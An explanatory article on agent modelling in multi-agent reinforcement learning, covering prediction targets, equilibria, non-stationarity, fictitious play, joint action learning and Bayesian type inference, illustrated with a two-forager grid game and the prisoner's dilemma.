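# How reinforcement learning agents model other agents

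## What does it mean for a learning agent to model another agent?

In agent modelling, one agent builds and uses predictions about another agent's next move, destination, preferences, beliefs or way of learning. An agent here is any program or robot that receives information about its surroundings and chooses actions. The modelled agent may be a partner, a rival or a bystander. Albrecht and Stone (2018), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, trace the idea from the beginnings of game theory through dialogue systems that had to infer what their users wanted and programs for chess, poker and simulated robot soccer. In reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and error, modelling becomes relevant as soon as a second agent enters the environment, because the reward for an action then depends on what the other agent does.

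Many papers still use the term "opponent modelling", which comes from early work on competitive games, even when the other agents are partners. Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024) prefer "agent modeling" for that reason in the field's textbook, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026) shorten "modeling of other agents" to MOA in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*. The abbreviation AMOA, for "agents modelling other agents", is uncommon.

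### Reinforcement learning with one agent and with several

At each step of a reinforcement learning problem, the agent observes the state of its environment, a full description of the situation at that moment, and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action, and the agent receives a reward, a single number determined by a reward function. The agent's policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of choosing each action a in each state s. The agent learns by trying actions, observing the rewards and changing its policy to increase its total reward over the long run. The reward never shows which action would have been right, and an action that brings a small reward now may lead to a state where much larger rewards are available.

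The usual measure of long-run reward is the discounted return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The discount factor weights future rewards, so only the next few count when γ is near 0, and distant ones count almost as much as immediate ones when γ is near 1. It can also be interpreted as the probability that the process continues after each step. Albrecht and colleagues give the example of a Mars rover whose battery fails with probability 0.05 after each move, so γ = 0.95.

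With several agents, a designer could in principle keep all this and treat the group as one agent with a very large set of actions. That set grows quickly with the number of agents. In the lecture slides *Introduction to Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by Herrmann and Abel, three foraging robots with six actions each have 6³ = 216 joint actions. A single controller also needs constant contact with every robot, and it makes no sense when the agents have different owners or conflicting interests. So researchers usually give each agent its own policy and describe the situation as a partially observable stochastic game.

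A small foraging game shows what modeling another agent involves. Two foragers start side by side in the middle of a grid, with one piece of food at the left edge and one at the right edge, equally far away. A forager earns 1 only if it reaches food that the other has not taken. If both reach the same piece at the same moment, they split it and earn 0.5 each. An episode, or one run of the game, is long enough for a forager to turn back after a step or two but too short to collect both pieces.

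| Element | What it specifies | In the foraging game |
|---|---|---|
| Agents, I | Who acts | The two foragers |
| States, S | Every possible situation | Where each forager is and which food remains |
| Initial state distribution, μ | How an episode starts | Both foragers in the middle, both pieces present |
| Actions, Aᵢ | What agent i can do | Step up, down, left or right, or stay |
| Transition function, T | The probability of each next state, given the state and the actions of all agents | Foragers move one cell; food disappears when a forager reaches it |
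| Reward function, Rᵢ | What agent i earns at each step | 1, 0.5 or 0 |
| Observations, Oᵢ | What agent i might perceive | The contents of the cells in view |
| Observation function, Zᵢ | The probability of each observation, given the state and the agents' last actions | Shows nearby cells and hides distant ones |

The tie rule comes from an experiment in *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?* (Petran and Edelkamp, 2026), in which two agents competed for five or seven pieces of food on grids of 11 by 11 cells, with walls and a limited range of sight. That game is constant-sum, meaning that whatever one forager collects, the other loses. The two-food version is less competitive because its episodes are short. The foragers earn a total of 2 if they go separate ways but only 1 if they collide, so each benefits when the other collects food on the far side of the grid.

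Two entries in the table make learning harder. The transition function depends on everyone's actions, so no agent can work out the consequences of its own action without assuming something about what the others do. And an agent that receives observations instead of states has to base its policy on its history of observations, because the latest one may leave out something important, such as the position of a forager that has walked out of sight. Sometimes the other agents' actions are hidden too, as in robot soccer, where a player may have to infer a pass from the movement of the ball. Under the standard assumption in multi-agent reinforcement learning, as Albrecht and colleagues describe it, agents do not know the transition function or the reward functions in advance, including the reward functions of other agents.

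### What a model takes in and what it predicts

Albrecht and Stone define an agent model as a function that takes some portion of the observed interaction history and predicts some property of the modelled agent. If h is what the modelling agent has observed so far and x is the property, the model gives either a best guess at x or a probability P(x | h) for each possible value of x. The definition is broad enough to include both a neural network and the fixed rule "it will do what it did last time". The model need not resemble the modelled agent's inner workings. It differs from a model of the rest of the environment because the modelled agent has aims and may be learning.

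In multi-agent reinforcement learning, models of other agents most often predict the next action or, more fully, the policy, which gives the probability of each action in each situation. A model may instead predict the other agent's goal, which is the state or outcome that agent is currently trying to reach. It may also predict the reward function underlying the goal, which scores all outcomes and so also determines what the agent will pursue once its current goal is out of reach. Under partial observability, a model may have to predict the other agent's beliefs about the state of the world. It may also predict how the other agent learns, meaning how its policy will change after a given experience.

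These targets draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Suppose that the modelling agent sees the other forager take one step to the left.

As evidence about the policy, the step is a single observation that this forager went left in the middle cell when both pieces of food were present. A simple tally of such observations gives no information about what the forager will do in any cell where the modelling agent has not yet watched it.

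An observer can learn more from a forager's step by treating it as evidence about the forager's goal. Suppose the forager is heading for food on either the left or the right, with both equally likely beforehand, and that it steps towards its goal nine times in ten and the other way once in ten. If it steps left, Bayes' rule puts the probability that it is heading for the left-hand food at 0.9. The observer can then predict how the forager will move in cells it has never visited, including that it will walk round a wall if one stands in its way.

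The reward function is harder to infer than the goal. A forager that earns reward from either piece of food heads left half the time, so it had a 0.5 chance of making the observed step, while one that earns reward only from the left-hand piece had a 0.9 chance. If the modelling agent initially considers the two reward functions equally likely, the step raises the probability of the left-only one to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5), about 0.64. This is much weaker than the conclusion about the goal, but it would be more useful if the modelling agent could become more certain of it, because the reward function helps predict what the forager will do if the left-hand food vanishes. An either-food forager would turn round, while a left-only forager would have no reason to.

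Beliefs complicate the inference. A forager that cannot see the food on the right may go left because that is the only food it knows about, so a false belief can explain the step as well as an unusual reward function can. The modelling agent can learn almost nothing from a single step about how the forager learns. It would have to watch across episodes to see, for instance, whether a forager that lost the race to the food on the left last time goes right this time.

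Any model of another agent rests on assumptions about that agent. Albrecht and Stone ask whether the modelled agent chooses deterministically or at random, and whether its behaviour is fixed or changes. They also ask whether the modelling agent knows which features of the history the modelled agent responds to, and whether several modelled agents choose independently of one another. The simplest fixed agent reacts only to its latest observation, so P(a | h) = P(a | oₜ), where a is its action, h the history and oₜ the latest observation. This assumption fails if the agent is itself building models of others. Early methods mostly assumed fixed behaviour because tracking change was too hard.

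Probably no single prediction target is best for all tasks. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two games. In rock-paper-scissors only the opponent's next action matters, while in chess a strong player has to think about positions many moves ahead. The paper's system learns four kinds of prediction side by side (the others' actions, the others' observations, future states, and the modelling agent's own future rewards) and learns from the task how to weight them. Predicting the agent's own rewards stretches the definition of modelling another agent, and counts only because the others' behaviour helps determine those rewards.

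### Two ways to use a model

The modelling agent can use its predictions to plan if it also has a model of the environment. For each available action, it simulates the other agent's predicted reply, works out the resulting state and repeats this for some number of steps. It then picks the action with the best average result. In the foraging game, suppose both foragers walk straight to their food and the model gives a probability of 0.8 that the other forager will go left. Going right then earns 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9 on average, while going left earns 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6.

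The alternative is to feed the prediction into a learned policy as another input, which the policy learns to use during training. The input doesn't have to be readable by a person. For example, Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues use an embedding, a short vector of numbers that a neural network computes to summarize how the others are behaving. Petran and Edelkamp use a more legible input, a heatmap of the grid that shows where the other forager is probably heading. They lay it over the map of walls and food, and a network uses the combined map to estimate the value of each action.

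The two uses fail in different ways. A plain planner treats the prediction as correct, so a bad model leads directly to bad actions. A learned policy can come to ignore a bad model, but it can also ignore one that would have become good. Petran and Edelkamp had this problem when they trained both networks from scratch together. The early heatmaps were noise, so the value network learned to ignore them and rarely learned to use them later. They had to train the model beforehand on games between scripted foragers.

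Some uses fall between these or outside them. An agent can keep a set of ready-made strategies and use its model to choose one, such as a strategy that works well against "aggressive" players. A chess tutor can model a pupil to point out the pupil's weaknesses, without trying to win.

### Best responses and equilibria

Let πᵢ be agent i's policy, π₋ᵢ the policies of all the other agents, and Uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) agent i's expected return when they all play together. A best response to π₋ᵢ is any policy πᵢ that maximizes Uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ). For example, the best response to a forager that always goes left is to go right. There can be more than one best response. Every policy is a best response to an opponent that picks rock, paper and scissors at random with equal probability, because they all do equally well. A modelling agent rarely knows π₋ᵢ, so it computes a best response to its model of π₋ᵢ, which may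 do poorly against the actual policies if the model is inaccurate.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each agent, in which each is a best response to the others, so no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. John Nash proved in 1950 that every one-shot game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise. Many games have several. If the two foragers each commit to a side at the start, there are three equilibria: one forager goes left and the other right, the same with the roles swapped, or each tosses a fair coin. Each forager earns 1 in the first two and 0.75 on average in the third. The definition of an equilibrium doesn't determine who goes left, but a forager can use evidence about the other to choose a side.

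Equilibrium policies also don't adapt to the weaknesses of the actual opponent. Albrecht and colleagues illustrate this with Michael Littman's 1994 experiment on a simplified one-on-one soccer game, played on a 4-by-5 grid. One learner aimed for the equilibrium policy, which is safe against the worst possible opponent. Another used ordinary single-agent learning and treated its opponent as part of the environment. Against a hand-written opponent, the equilibrium learner won 53.7% of episodes and the ordinary learner won 76.3%, because the ordinary learner's policy happened to exploit flaws in the hand-written one. Against opponents trained specifically to beat them, the equilibrium learner still won 37.5% of episodes and the ordinary learner won none. Much of the appeal of agent modelling is the hope of exploiting an opponent's weaknesses without becoming so vulnerable to opponents like these.

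An equilibrium can also be bad for everyone in it. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two prisoners who committed a crime together face separate interrogations. Staying silent counts as cooperating with the other prisoner, and confessing counts as defecting. Tuyls and Stone, in *Multiagent Learning Paradigms*, give these payoffs, with the row player's first and higher numbers better:

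| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 5 instead of 3. If the other player defects, defecting earns 1 instead of 0. Defection is the best response either way, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to defect and earn 1 each, although each would earn 3 if both cooperated.

In the foraging game, an agent can use a good forecast of the other agent's action to choose its own. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, even a perfect forecast doesn't help, because defecting earns more whatever the other agent does. Prediction can become useful when the game is repeated. For example, a player following the "tit-for-tat" policy copies the other player's previous action, so an agent that defects against it in one round loses its cooperation in the next. An agent that can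 predict how the other player's actions depend on its own, and not merely the other player's next action, has a reason to cooperate.

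## How does modelling an agent differ from modelling the rest of the environment?

A reinforcement learning agent can often do well without any concept of another agent. If the other agents follow fixed policies, single-agent methods can learn their behaviour in the same way as any other feature of the environment, such as the positions of walls. This is the strongest argument that modelling an agent is no different from modelling the rest of the environment, and it can be stated exactly in mathematical terms.

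### Folding another agent into the environment

Call the modelling agent i and the modelled agent j. The game's transition function gives P(s′ | s, aᵢ, aⱼ), the probability of moving from state s to state s′ when the two agents choose actions aᵢ and aⱼ. Agent i doesn't know aⱼ when it chooses. But if agent j picks aⱼ with probability πⱼ(aⱼ | s), then the probability that it picks aⱼ and the game moves to s′ is πⱼ(aⱼ | s) P(s′ | s, aᵢ, aⱼ). Summing over everything agent j might do gives

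Pᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ πⱼ(aⱼ | s) P(s′ | s, aᵢ, aⱼ), where the sum runs over all aⱼ.

Averaging agent i's rewards in the same way gives Rᵢ(s, aᵢ). Agent j's actions no longer appear, which leaves a Markov decision process, the standard single-agent problem. Its defining feature, the Markov property, is that the next state depends only on the current state and the agent's own action. Malenfant (2026) proves in *Reinforcing the World's Edge* that the merged problem is equivalent to the game from agent i's point of view. Whatever policy agent i follows, both give the same probabilities for its sequences of states and actions, and the same expected return.

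The derivation assumes that πⱼ stays fixed, at least for the length of an episode, and that agent j reacts only to the current state. If agent j has a memory, the state must include its contents. In the corresponding formula in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each of the other agents reacts to its own observation instead of the full state. The averaging still works, provided that the state determines how likely each observation is. But agent i must see the whole state. Otherwise it faces a partially observable single-agent problem, and agent j's memory is among the things it can't see.

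In the earlier example, where the other forager goes left with probability 0.8, going right earns 0.9 on average and going left earns 0.6. An agent that has never represented the other forager will learn the same two values by going each way many times and averaging what it earns.

### Merged and separate models

Now suppose the other forager's habit reverses, so that it goes left with probability 0.2. Going right is then worth 0.6 and going left 0.9.

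An agent with a merged model has one entry for each of its own actions, and both are now wrong. It can correct an entry only by trying that action. If it always takes the action that looks best, it keeps going right while its estimate for that side falls from 0.9 towards 0.6, which is also its outdated estimate for the left. It can stay near this tie for a long time unless it deliberately explores. An agent that models the other forager separately has a record of what happens for each combination of choices, and that record is still correct. Whichever way it goes itself, it sees the other forager going right, lowers its estimated probability of the other going left from 0.8 to 0.2, and recalculates the value of both sides. This requires seeing where the other forager goes. It also depends on the model predicting a destination, since a model that counted the other forager's moves in each cell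 would have many numbers to revise.

The same choice comes up in the design of world models, which are learned simulators that an agent can use for planning or practice. In *NashDreamer*, Holeček and Lisý (2026) describe a problem they call "policy-physics entanglement". A world model that doesn't receive the opponent's actions can't separate the rules of the environment from the opponent's habits, so it learns how the world works against that one opponent. They tested this in a version of rock-paper-scissors that doubles the rewards whenever at least one player chooses paper. A model that received both players' actions learned the payoffs perfectly, while a model that received only one player's action ended up with a larger error than it had with its random starting values. They measured error against the true payoffs, so the result shows that the second model had not learned the game, but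 not that it predicted badly against its current opponent. They also argue that a strong opponent would exploit such a model by choosing the actions for which it is most wrong.

*NashDreamer* avoids the problem by using both players' actions and observations during training, and only the agent's own observations during play. In *Model-based Multi-agent Policy Optimization with Adaptive Opponent-wise Rollouts*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021) instead have each agent learn a model of the environment's dynamics and a separate model of each other agent. They derive a bound on the gap between simulated and real returns. For a simulation of k steps, the bound includes k times the dynamics model's error and k + 1 times the sum of the agent models' errors. With three other agents, five steps and equal errors in every model, the dynamics model contributes 5 units of error and the agent models contribute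 18. Their method therefore uses the least accurate agent models for the fewest steps, then asks the real agents what they would do, though a real rival might not answer. It reached about the same final performance as the methods they compared it with, using fewer samples.

A separate dynamics model can be reused when the opponent changes. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Based Opponent Modeling*, used one to adapt to fixed-policy, learning and reasoning opponents. But as *Co-Learning Empirical Games and World Models* (2023) points out, the training data has to cover the strategies that the model will face later. If the other forager always went left during training, the model has no data on collisions on the right.

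Despite these arguments, most world models still treat other agents as part of the environment, according to *Multiplayer Interactive World Models with Representation Autoencoders* (2026). In *Dreaming of Others*, Leroy-Stone (2026) proposes splitting a world model's internal state into one part for the environment and another for teammates, but has not yet tested the idea.

A policy can depend on particular partners in much the same way. In a case study in *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (2025), agents that adapted to each other in training settled on conventions that failed with partners that didn't adapt. The same networks learned sounder policies when the task required them to use their observations, so the paper attributes the failure to the benchmark's design.

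### Other agents learn

A learning agent differs from other changing parts of the environment in why it changes. Weather changes, wheels wear down, and single-agent researchers already study environments that drift. But the other forager changes its habits because of rewards it received, and those rewards depended partly on what the modelling agent did, whereas the weather doesn't respond to the agent's behaviour. In Malenfant's analysis, the game as a whole stays the same, and only the merged problem that each agent faces drifts as the others learn.

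Researchers call this kind of drift non-stationarity. In the merged formula, Pᵢ changes because πⱼ changes. As *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains, an agent's expected return can therefore rise or fall while its own policy and the objective environment stay fixed. Maisonhaute and colleagues say the effect is stronger the less the agents know about each other's policies.

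Non-stationarity breaks the guarantees of single-agent methods. Q-learning, for example, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the long-run reward for taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. After each step, it moves the estimate a fraction α of the way towards r + γ max Q(s′, b), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action b in the next state s′. The estimates converge to the true values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and α shrinks at a suitable rate. Shrinking α makes each estimate an average over an increasingly long past, which cancels out noise as long as all the samples come from the same distribution.

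When the other agents change their behaviour, old samples no longer reflect the current environment. Suppose the modelling agent has gone right 100 times, at an average reward of 0.9, when the other forager's habit flips. If it weights all its experience equally, then after another 100 tries its estimate will still be about 0.75, though the true value is now 0.6. Keeping α constant reduces the weight of old experience faster, but then the estimates never stop fluctuating. The Markov property can also fail, because what a learner does next depends on its past experience as well as the current state. Laurent, Matignon and Le Fort-Piat (2011), in *The World of Independent Learners Is Not Markovian*, give formal conditions under which this happens.

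Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2003), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning: A Critical Survey*, object to plain Q-learning in games for two further reasons. Q-learning defines the value of an action as though the other agents' actions made no difference, and it values the next state by the agent's own best action there, which isn't sensible if the result also depends on what others do. The first problem is easily fixed by learning a value Q(s, aᵢ, aⱼ) for each combination of actions. But to calculate the value of its own action from these, the agent needs some belief about how likely each aⱼ is, and an agent model is one way to get it.

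Modelling another agent is harder when both agents learn. Suppose each forager chooses the best response to the other's last move, and both start by going left. Each expects the other to go left again, so both go right, and in the next episode both go left. They collide in every episode and earn 0.5 each, when they could have earned 1 each.

Q-learning that ignores other agents has had some success in practice, even without a guarantee, and Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang, in *Independent learning in stochastic games*, review simple learning rules that agents can follow independently. How well such methods work depends a lot on how fast the other agents change. Malenfant works out how long a learned pattern stays useful. A pattern is something that happens in most of the agent's successful episodes, such as finding the key before reaching the door. If the probabilities of whole episodes shift by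 ε, and the agent originally succeeded in a fraction p₀ of them, the share of successes that contain the pattern falls by at most ε/p₀. A shift of 0.02 can lower this share by up to 0.2 if the agent originally succeeded one time in ten, but by at most 0.04 if it succeeded half the time. The guaranteed lifetime of a pattern is roughly inversely proportional to the other agents' learning rate, so it roughly doubles if they learn half as fast.

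### Private information and memory

Machines have hidden state too. A lift, for example, stores a list of calls that people in the corridor cannot see. Hidden memory makes any system difficult to predict. Albrecht and Stone note that learning a finite automaton (a machine with a limited number of internal states) from its observed behaviour is NP-complete, even approximately, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. This result applies whether the automaton represents an opponent or a vending machine.

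A modelling agent can often infer what another agent remembers from what that agent has been in a position to see. If a wall has stood between another forager and some food, that forager probably doesn't know about the food. Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments*, formalise this as two steps of inference. Agent i uses its own history to estimate what agent j has observed, and then uses that estimate to predict agent j's policy. This doesn't sharply separate agents from the rest of the environment, since a lift that stops for someone who has already taken the stairs is also acting on outdated information. But another agent's memory, unlike the lift's, may include an estimate of the modelling agent itself. To predict the other agent, the modelling agent then needs to know how it has appeared to that agent.

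*MetaMind* (2026) concludes that the standard predictors from single-agent world models can't handle such effects reliably, and that prediction requires inferring hidden goals and beliefs. This conclusion seems too strong in principle, because a predictor with enough memory and data could learn the same regularities without a component for beliefs. The main reason to represent beliefs explicitly is that data about any one agent is usually scarce.

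### Responses to the modelling agent

Almost everything in an environment responds to what an agent does, and even a response that looks social can be part of an ordinary single-agent problem. Tit-for-tat, for example, copies the agent's last action, so it needs only one bit of memory, which a learner can treat as the state. In the "friendly" state, cooperating earns 3 and keeps the state friendly, while defecting earns 5 and makes it hostile. In the hostile state, cooperating earns 0 and makes the state friendly again, while defecting earns 1 and keeps it hostile. Starting from the friendly state, cooperating forever is worth 3/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. Alternating between defection and cooperation, starting with defection, is worth 5/(1 − γ²). Cooperating forever is better whenever γ is above 2/3, and Q-learning can discover this without representing a second player.

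Treating the other agent as part of the environment becomes inadequate when that agent responds to the modelling agent's policy, not just its actions. A ball reacts only to the kick, but a goalkeeper who has studied the kicker's habits may dive before the kick because of them. If the goalkeeper is also trying to predict what the kicker expects, an accurate model of either player has to include that player's model of the other. A later section covers this problem of mutual prediction.

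How much this difference matters depends on how much influence the modelling agent has. Shoham and colleagues describe a competition between automated trading programs that mostly didn't model what the others believed. The programs forecast prices and treated them as external events instead of something their own trades could move. Ignoring its own influence may make very little difference to an agent in a market with many traders, but an agent that does so when there are only two foragers could lose half the food.

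### Goals and unseen situations

The foragers in the previous section showed how a modelling agent can use another agent's goal to predict behaviour in cells it has never watched. Parts of the physical world are predictable in a similar way. Water flows downhill round a new obstacle, and a thermostat returns a room to its set temperature after someone opens a window. The thermostat could count as a very simple agent.

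A goal determines behaviour less rigidly than a slope or a set temperature does, because how an agent pursues it depends on the agent's beliefs and the means it has. To take advantage of this, the modelling agent has to represent the goal separately from the map. If someone builds a wall, it can then combine the new map with the old goal to predict the detour. A model that stores only how the whole scene usually changes needs new data for every cell the wall affects. The prediction can go wrong if the modelled agent isn't pursuing the goal. For example, a forager that has only learned to step left in familiar cells may walk into the wall and stay there.

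### Five ways to cope with changing agents

None of these properties belongs only to agents, so where to draw the line between an agent and the rest of the environment is partly a design decision. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues sort learning algorithms into five categories by how they deal with other agents that change. The researchers order the categories by how sophisticated their assumptions are and illustrate each with the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

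The simplest way to model an agent whose behaviour changes is to ignore the change. Fictitious play, a method from 1951, does this by counting the opponent's past actions, treating their frequencies as a fixed policy and playing the best response to it. If the opponent in a repeated prisoner's dilemma cooperates at random a quarter of the time, the best response is to defect. If the opponent then switches to tit-for-tat, always defecting is no longer the best response. Fictitious play has an explicit model of the other agent, so having a separate model is not enough to cope with change.

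Some algorithms forget, continually replacing old information with new. One example is WoLF-PHC (WoLF stands for "win or learn fast"), which takes small learning steps when it is doing well and large ones when it is doing badly. It is designed to settle on a stable policy when both players use it, and it loses its convergence guarantees against an opponent that learns differently.

An agent can also respond to target opponents, the kinds of opponent its designer has decided in advance to prepare for. It might assume that the opponent switches at random between the strategies tit-for-tat, Bully and Pavlov (which cooperates if both players did the same thing in the last round). The agent treats each strategy as a separate mode of the environment with its own fixed rules. If the opponent also uses a strategy that isn't on the list, the agent's policy will usually be worse than it could be. The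 cautious learner in Littman's soccer experiment also belongs in this category, because it prepares for an opponent that tries to minimise the learner's reward.

Other algorithms learn opponent models without a list. They assume that the opponent follows a fixed strategy and changes it only occasionally. When the strategy changes, they learn a new model, and some keep the old one in case the opponent returns to that strategy. They don't account for the possibility that the opponent may be reasoning about them.

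The remaining category, theory of mind, deals with that possibility. If the opponent expects the agent to use one of a few basic strategies, the agent can work out the opponent's best response to those, and then its own best response to that. Someone has to specify the basic strategies beforehand, and the calculations can require a lot of computing power.

An algorithm that is sophisticated in one respect may be simple in another. Five of the seven theory-of-mind algorithms in the survey, for example, assume that the opponent doesn't adapt during the interaction. Most of the forgetting algorithms are designed for opponents that change gradually, while most of those that learn models are designed for sudden changes. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also addresses sudden changes. It tries to detect when a data source changes, so that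 an agent can tell when a teammate has adopted a new policy.

Deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, at first mostly ignored the difference between other agents and the rest of the environment. In 2017, OpenAI's *Learning to model other minds*, which introduced a method that accounts for another agent's learning, remarked that even advanced deep reinforcement learning agents did not inherently distinguish another learner from, say, a tree. This described the standard algorithms of the time, but researchers elsewhere in the field had been building agent models for decades.

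The more recent criticism, made by Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, is that standard model-free reinforcement learning, which improves a policy without learning a model of the environment, is retrospective. It adjusts the policy to do well on data already collected, which is reasonable only if the future resembles the past. When other agents are also learning, they argue, an agent needs to learn prospectively, by predicting how the others will change and choosing a policy for that future. The two colliding foragers are a small example. Each had an accurate record of what the other had done, but a forecast that the other was about to switch sides would have been more useful.

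The argument against relying on old data is good when other agents are learning quickly, but weaker when they learn slowly or have stopped changing much. For forecasting, Meulemans and colleagues propose a mathematical framework that guarantees accurate predictions in the long run, but only if the hypotheses the agent considers from the start include the true description of the world and all its learners.

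## How can an agent learn what another agent will do?

The simplest way to predict another agent's actions is to count how often it has taken each one. More powerful methods start with a list of policies the agent might be following, or with a neural network already trained on many other agents. These methods can predict well after a few observations, where counting might need hundreds, but they can be badly wrong about an agent unlike any on the list or in the training data.

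### Counting past actions

In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed as a way to compute equilibria, an agent tracks how often the other player has taken each action and plays a best response to those frequencies. If the other forager has gone left in 7 of 10 episodes, the modelling agent predicts that it will go left with probability 0.7. Going right then earns 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85 on average and going left earns 0.65, so the modelling agent goes right.

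Action frequencies don't capture the order of the actions. A forager that alternates between left and right has gone each way half the time, so fictitious play gives each direction a probability of 0.5, even though the next move is certain. A modelling agent can fix this by keeping separate counts of the actions that follow each recent history. If it conditions on the forager's previous action, it soon learns that right always follows left.

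Longer histories capture more complicated habits, but the number of counts grows exponentially. If each observation can take m values, n observations have mⁿ possible combinations, and each combination needs its own distribution over the modelled agent's next action. Two foragers with five actions each have 25 joint actions, so remembering the last three joint actions takes up to 25³ = 15,625 distributions, and remembering the last five takes almost 10 million. Collecting enough data is usually a bigger problem than memory, because the agent has to see a combination several times before its frequencies are reliable, and most combinations may never come up.

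Albrecht and Stone describe several ways to choose which parts of the history to use. Jensen and colleagues (2005) count actions for every subset of the last n observations, then predict from the subset that gives the most certain prediction. With raw counts, a combination seen only once would look perfectly certain, so the method needs to correct for small samples. Chakraborty and Stone (2014) use the shortest history that predicts about as well as the longest one. In poker, Billings and colleagues (2004) group similar betting sequences and give recent actions more weight, in case the opponent changes its play. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2011) avoid an arbitrary initial guess by first predicting a Nash equilibrium, then gradually shifting the prediction towards the opponent's observed frequencies.

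An agent can also fill gaps in its counts by using similar situations. For example, a robot soccer player can look for past moments when the ball and the players were in roughly the same positions, and predict that the opponent will do what it did then. A person has to define which situations are similar, unless the method learns this.

*Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026) applies fictitious play to negotiation, where counting past moves is of little use because almost every sentence is new. Instead, a language model reads the record of earlier negotiations and plays the other side. The simulated opponent still represents average past behaviour, as in Brown's method. According to the paper's theoretical analysis, the learner can nevertheless adapt to an opponent that changes over time.

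### Joint action learning

Fictitious play requires the payoffs, which a reinforcement learning agent usually doesn't know in advance. In 1998, Caroline Claus and Craig Boutilier combined Brown's counts with learned values for each combination of actions, in a method called joint action learning. After each round of a repeated game, agent i does the following:

1. It adds agent j's action to its counts, which gives an estimated probability P(aⱼ) for each action.
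2. It moves its value for the joint action, Q(aᵢ, aⱼ), a fraction α of the way towards the reward it received.
3. It values each of its own actions by averaging over what agent j might do: V(aᵢ) = Σ P(aⱼ) Q(aᵢ, aⱼ), where the sum runs over all aⱼ.
4. It usually chooses the action with the highest V, and sometimes tries another.

Suppose all values start at 0 and α = 0.5. The modelling agent goes right in three episodes, while the other forager goes left twice and then right. The modelling agent earns rewards of 1, 1 and 0.5, so Q(right, left) rises to 0.5 and then 0.75, and Q(right, right) rises to 0.25. The estimated value of going right is ⅔ × 0.75 + ⅓ × 0.25, or about 0.58. The estimated value of going left is still 0 because the agent has never tried it, although going left would earn about 0.67 on average at these frequencies. The agent therefore still needs to explore, even if it predicts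 the other agent well.

In a game with several states, the agent can keep separate counts and values for each state. It then moves Q(s, aᵢ, aⱼ) towards the reward plus the discounted value of its best action in the next state. The value of each action is again averaged over the other agent's predicted actions. The agent needs to see what the others did, and its table of values grows quickly as more agents are added.

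### Choosing from a list of types

An agent that learns to predict another agent by counting its actions from scratch may still be learning when the interaction ends. Type-based reasoning avoids this by assuming that the modelled agent follows one of a list of known policies, called types. Each type takes the history so far and gives a probability for every action. An expert can write the types by hand, or the modelling agent can reuse models of agents it has met before.

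The modelling agent starts with a prior probability for each type. Whenever it observes an action, it updates these probabilities using Bayes' rule. It multiplies each type's probability by the probability of that action under that type, then rescales the results to add up to 1. To predict the next action, it averages the types' predictions, weighted by their current probabilities.

Suppose a left-leaning type steps left with probability 0.9, a coin-flipping type steps left with probability 0.5, and the modelling agent initially considers them equally likely. The modelling agent then sees the other forager step left three times.

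| Steps left observed | Probability of the left-leaning type | Predicted probability that the next step is left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The probability of three steps left is 0.9³ = 0.729 for the left-leaning type and 0.5³ = 0.125 for the coin-flipping type. The posterior probability of the left-leaning type is therefore 0.729/(0.729 + 0.125), or about 0.85, and the predicted probability that the next step is left is 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.5, or about 0.84. Using the raw count alone, that probability would be 1. If the types also specify what a forager does near walls or when food disappears, the three steps improve those predictions as well.

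Suppose the forager steps left with probability 0.7, so neither type is correct. Each step left multiplies the odds in favour of the left-leaning type by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each step right multiplies them by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. After 100 steps, 70 of them left, the odds are 1.8⁷⁰ × 0.2³⁰, or less than 1 in 1,000. The modelling agent is almost certain that it faces the coin-flipping type, so it predicts left with probability 0.5, whereas counting the forager's past steps would give 0.7. If the forager's true probability were 0.75, the modelling agent would eventually become just as certain of the left-leaning type.

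As Albrecht and Stone point out, the modelling agent can't tell from its beliefs alone that its list of types is wrong. The probabilities of the listed types always add up to 1, however badly all of them predict. The agent needs a separate check, such as calculating how likely the observed actions would be if the type it considers most probable were correct. For example, an agent that really chose its steps by coin flip would have only about a 4 in 100,000 chance of stepping left 70 or more times in 100 steps. If a type gives an action probability 0, observing that action once eliminates the type permanently, and if every type gives it probability 0, the update divides by zero.

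A missing type does little harm if a similar one is on the list. Barrett and colleagues (2011) found this in a pursuit game on a grid, where the planner simulated possible futures by repeatedly sampling a type for each other agent from its current beliefs. Another solution is to give types adjustable parameters. The list might include "steps left with probability p", and the agent could estimate p while comparing this type with others. That would cover the 0.7 forager. A type can be any function of the history, so it can even contain a learning algorithm.

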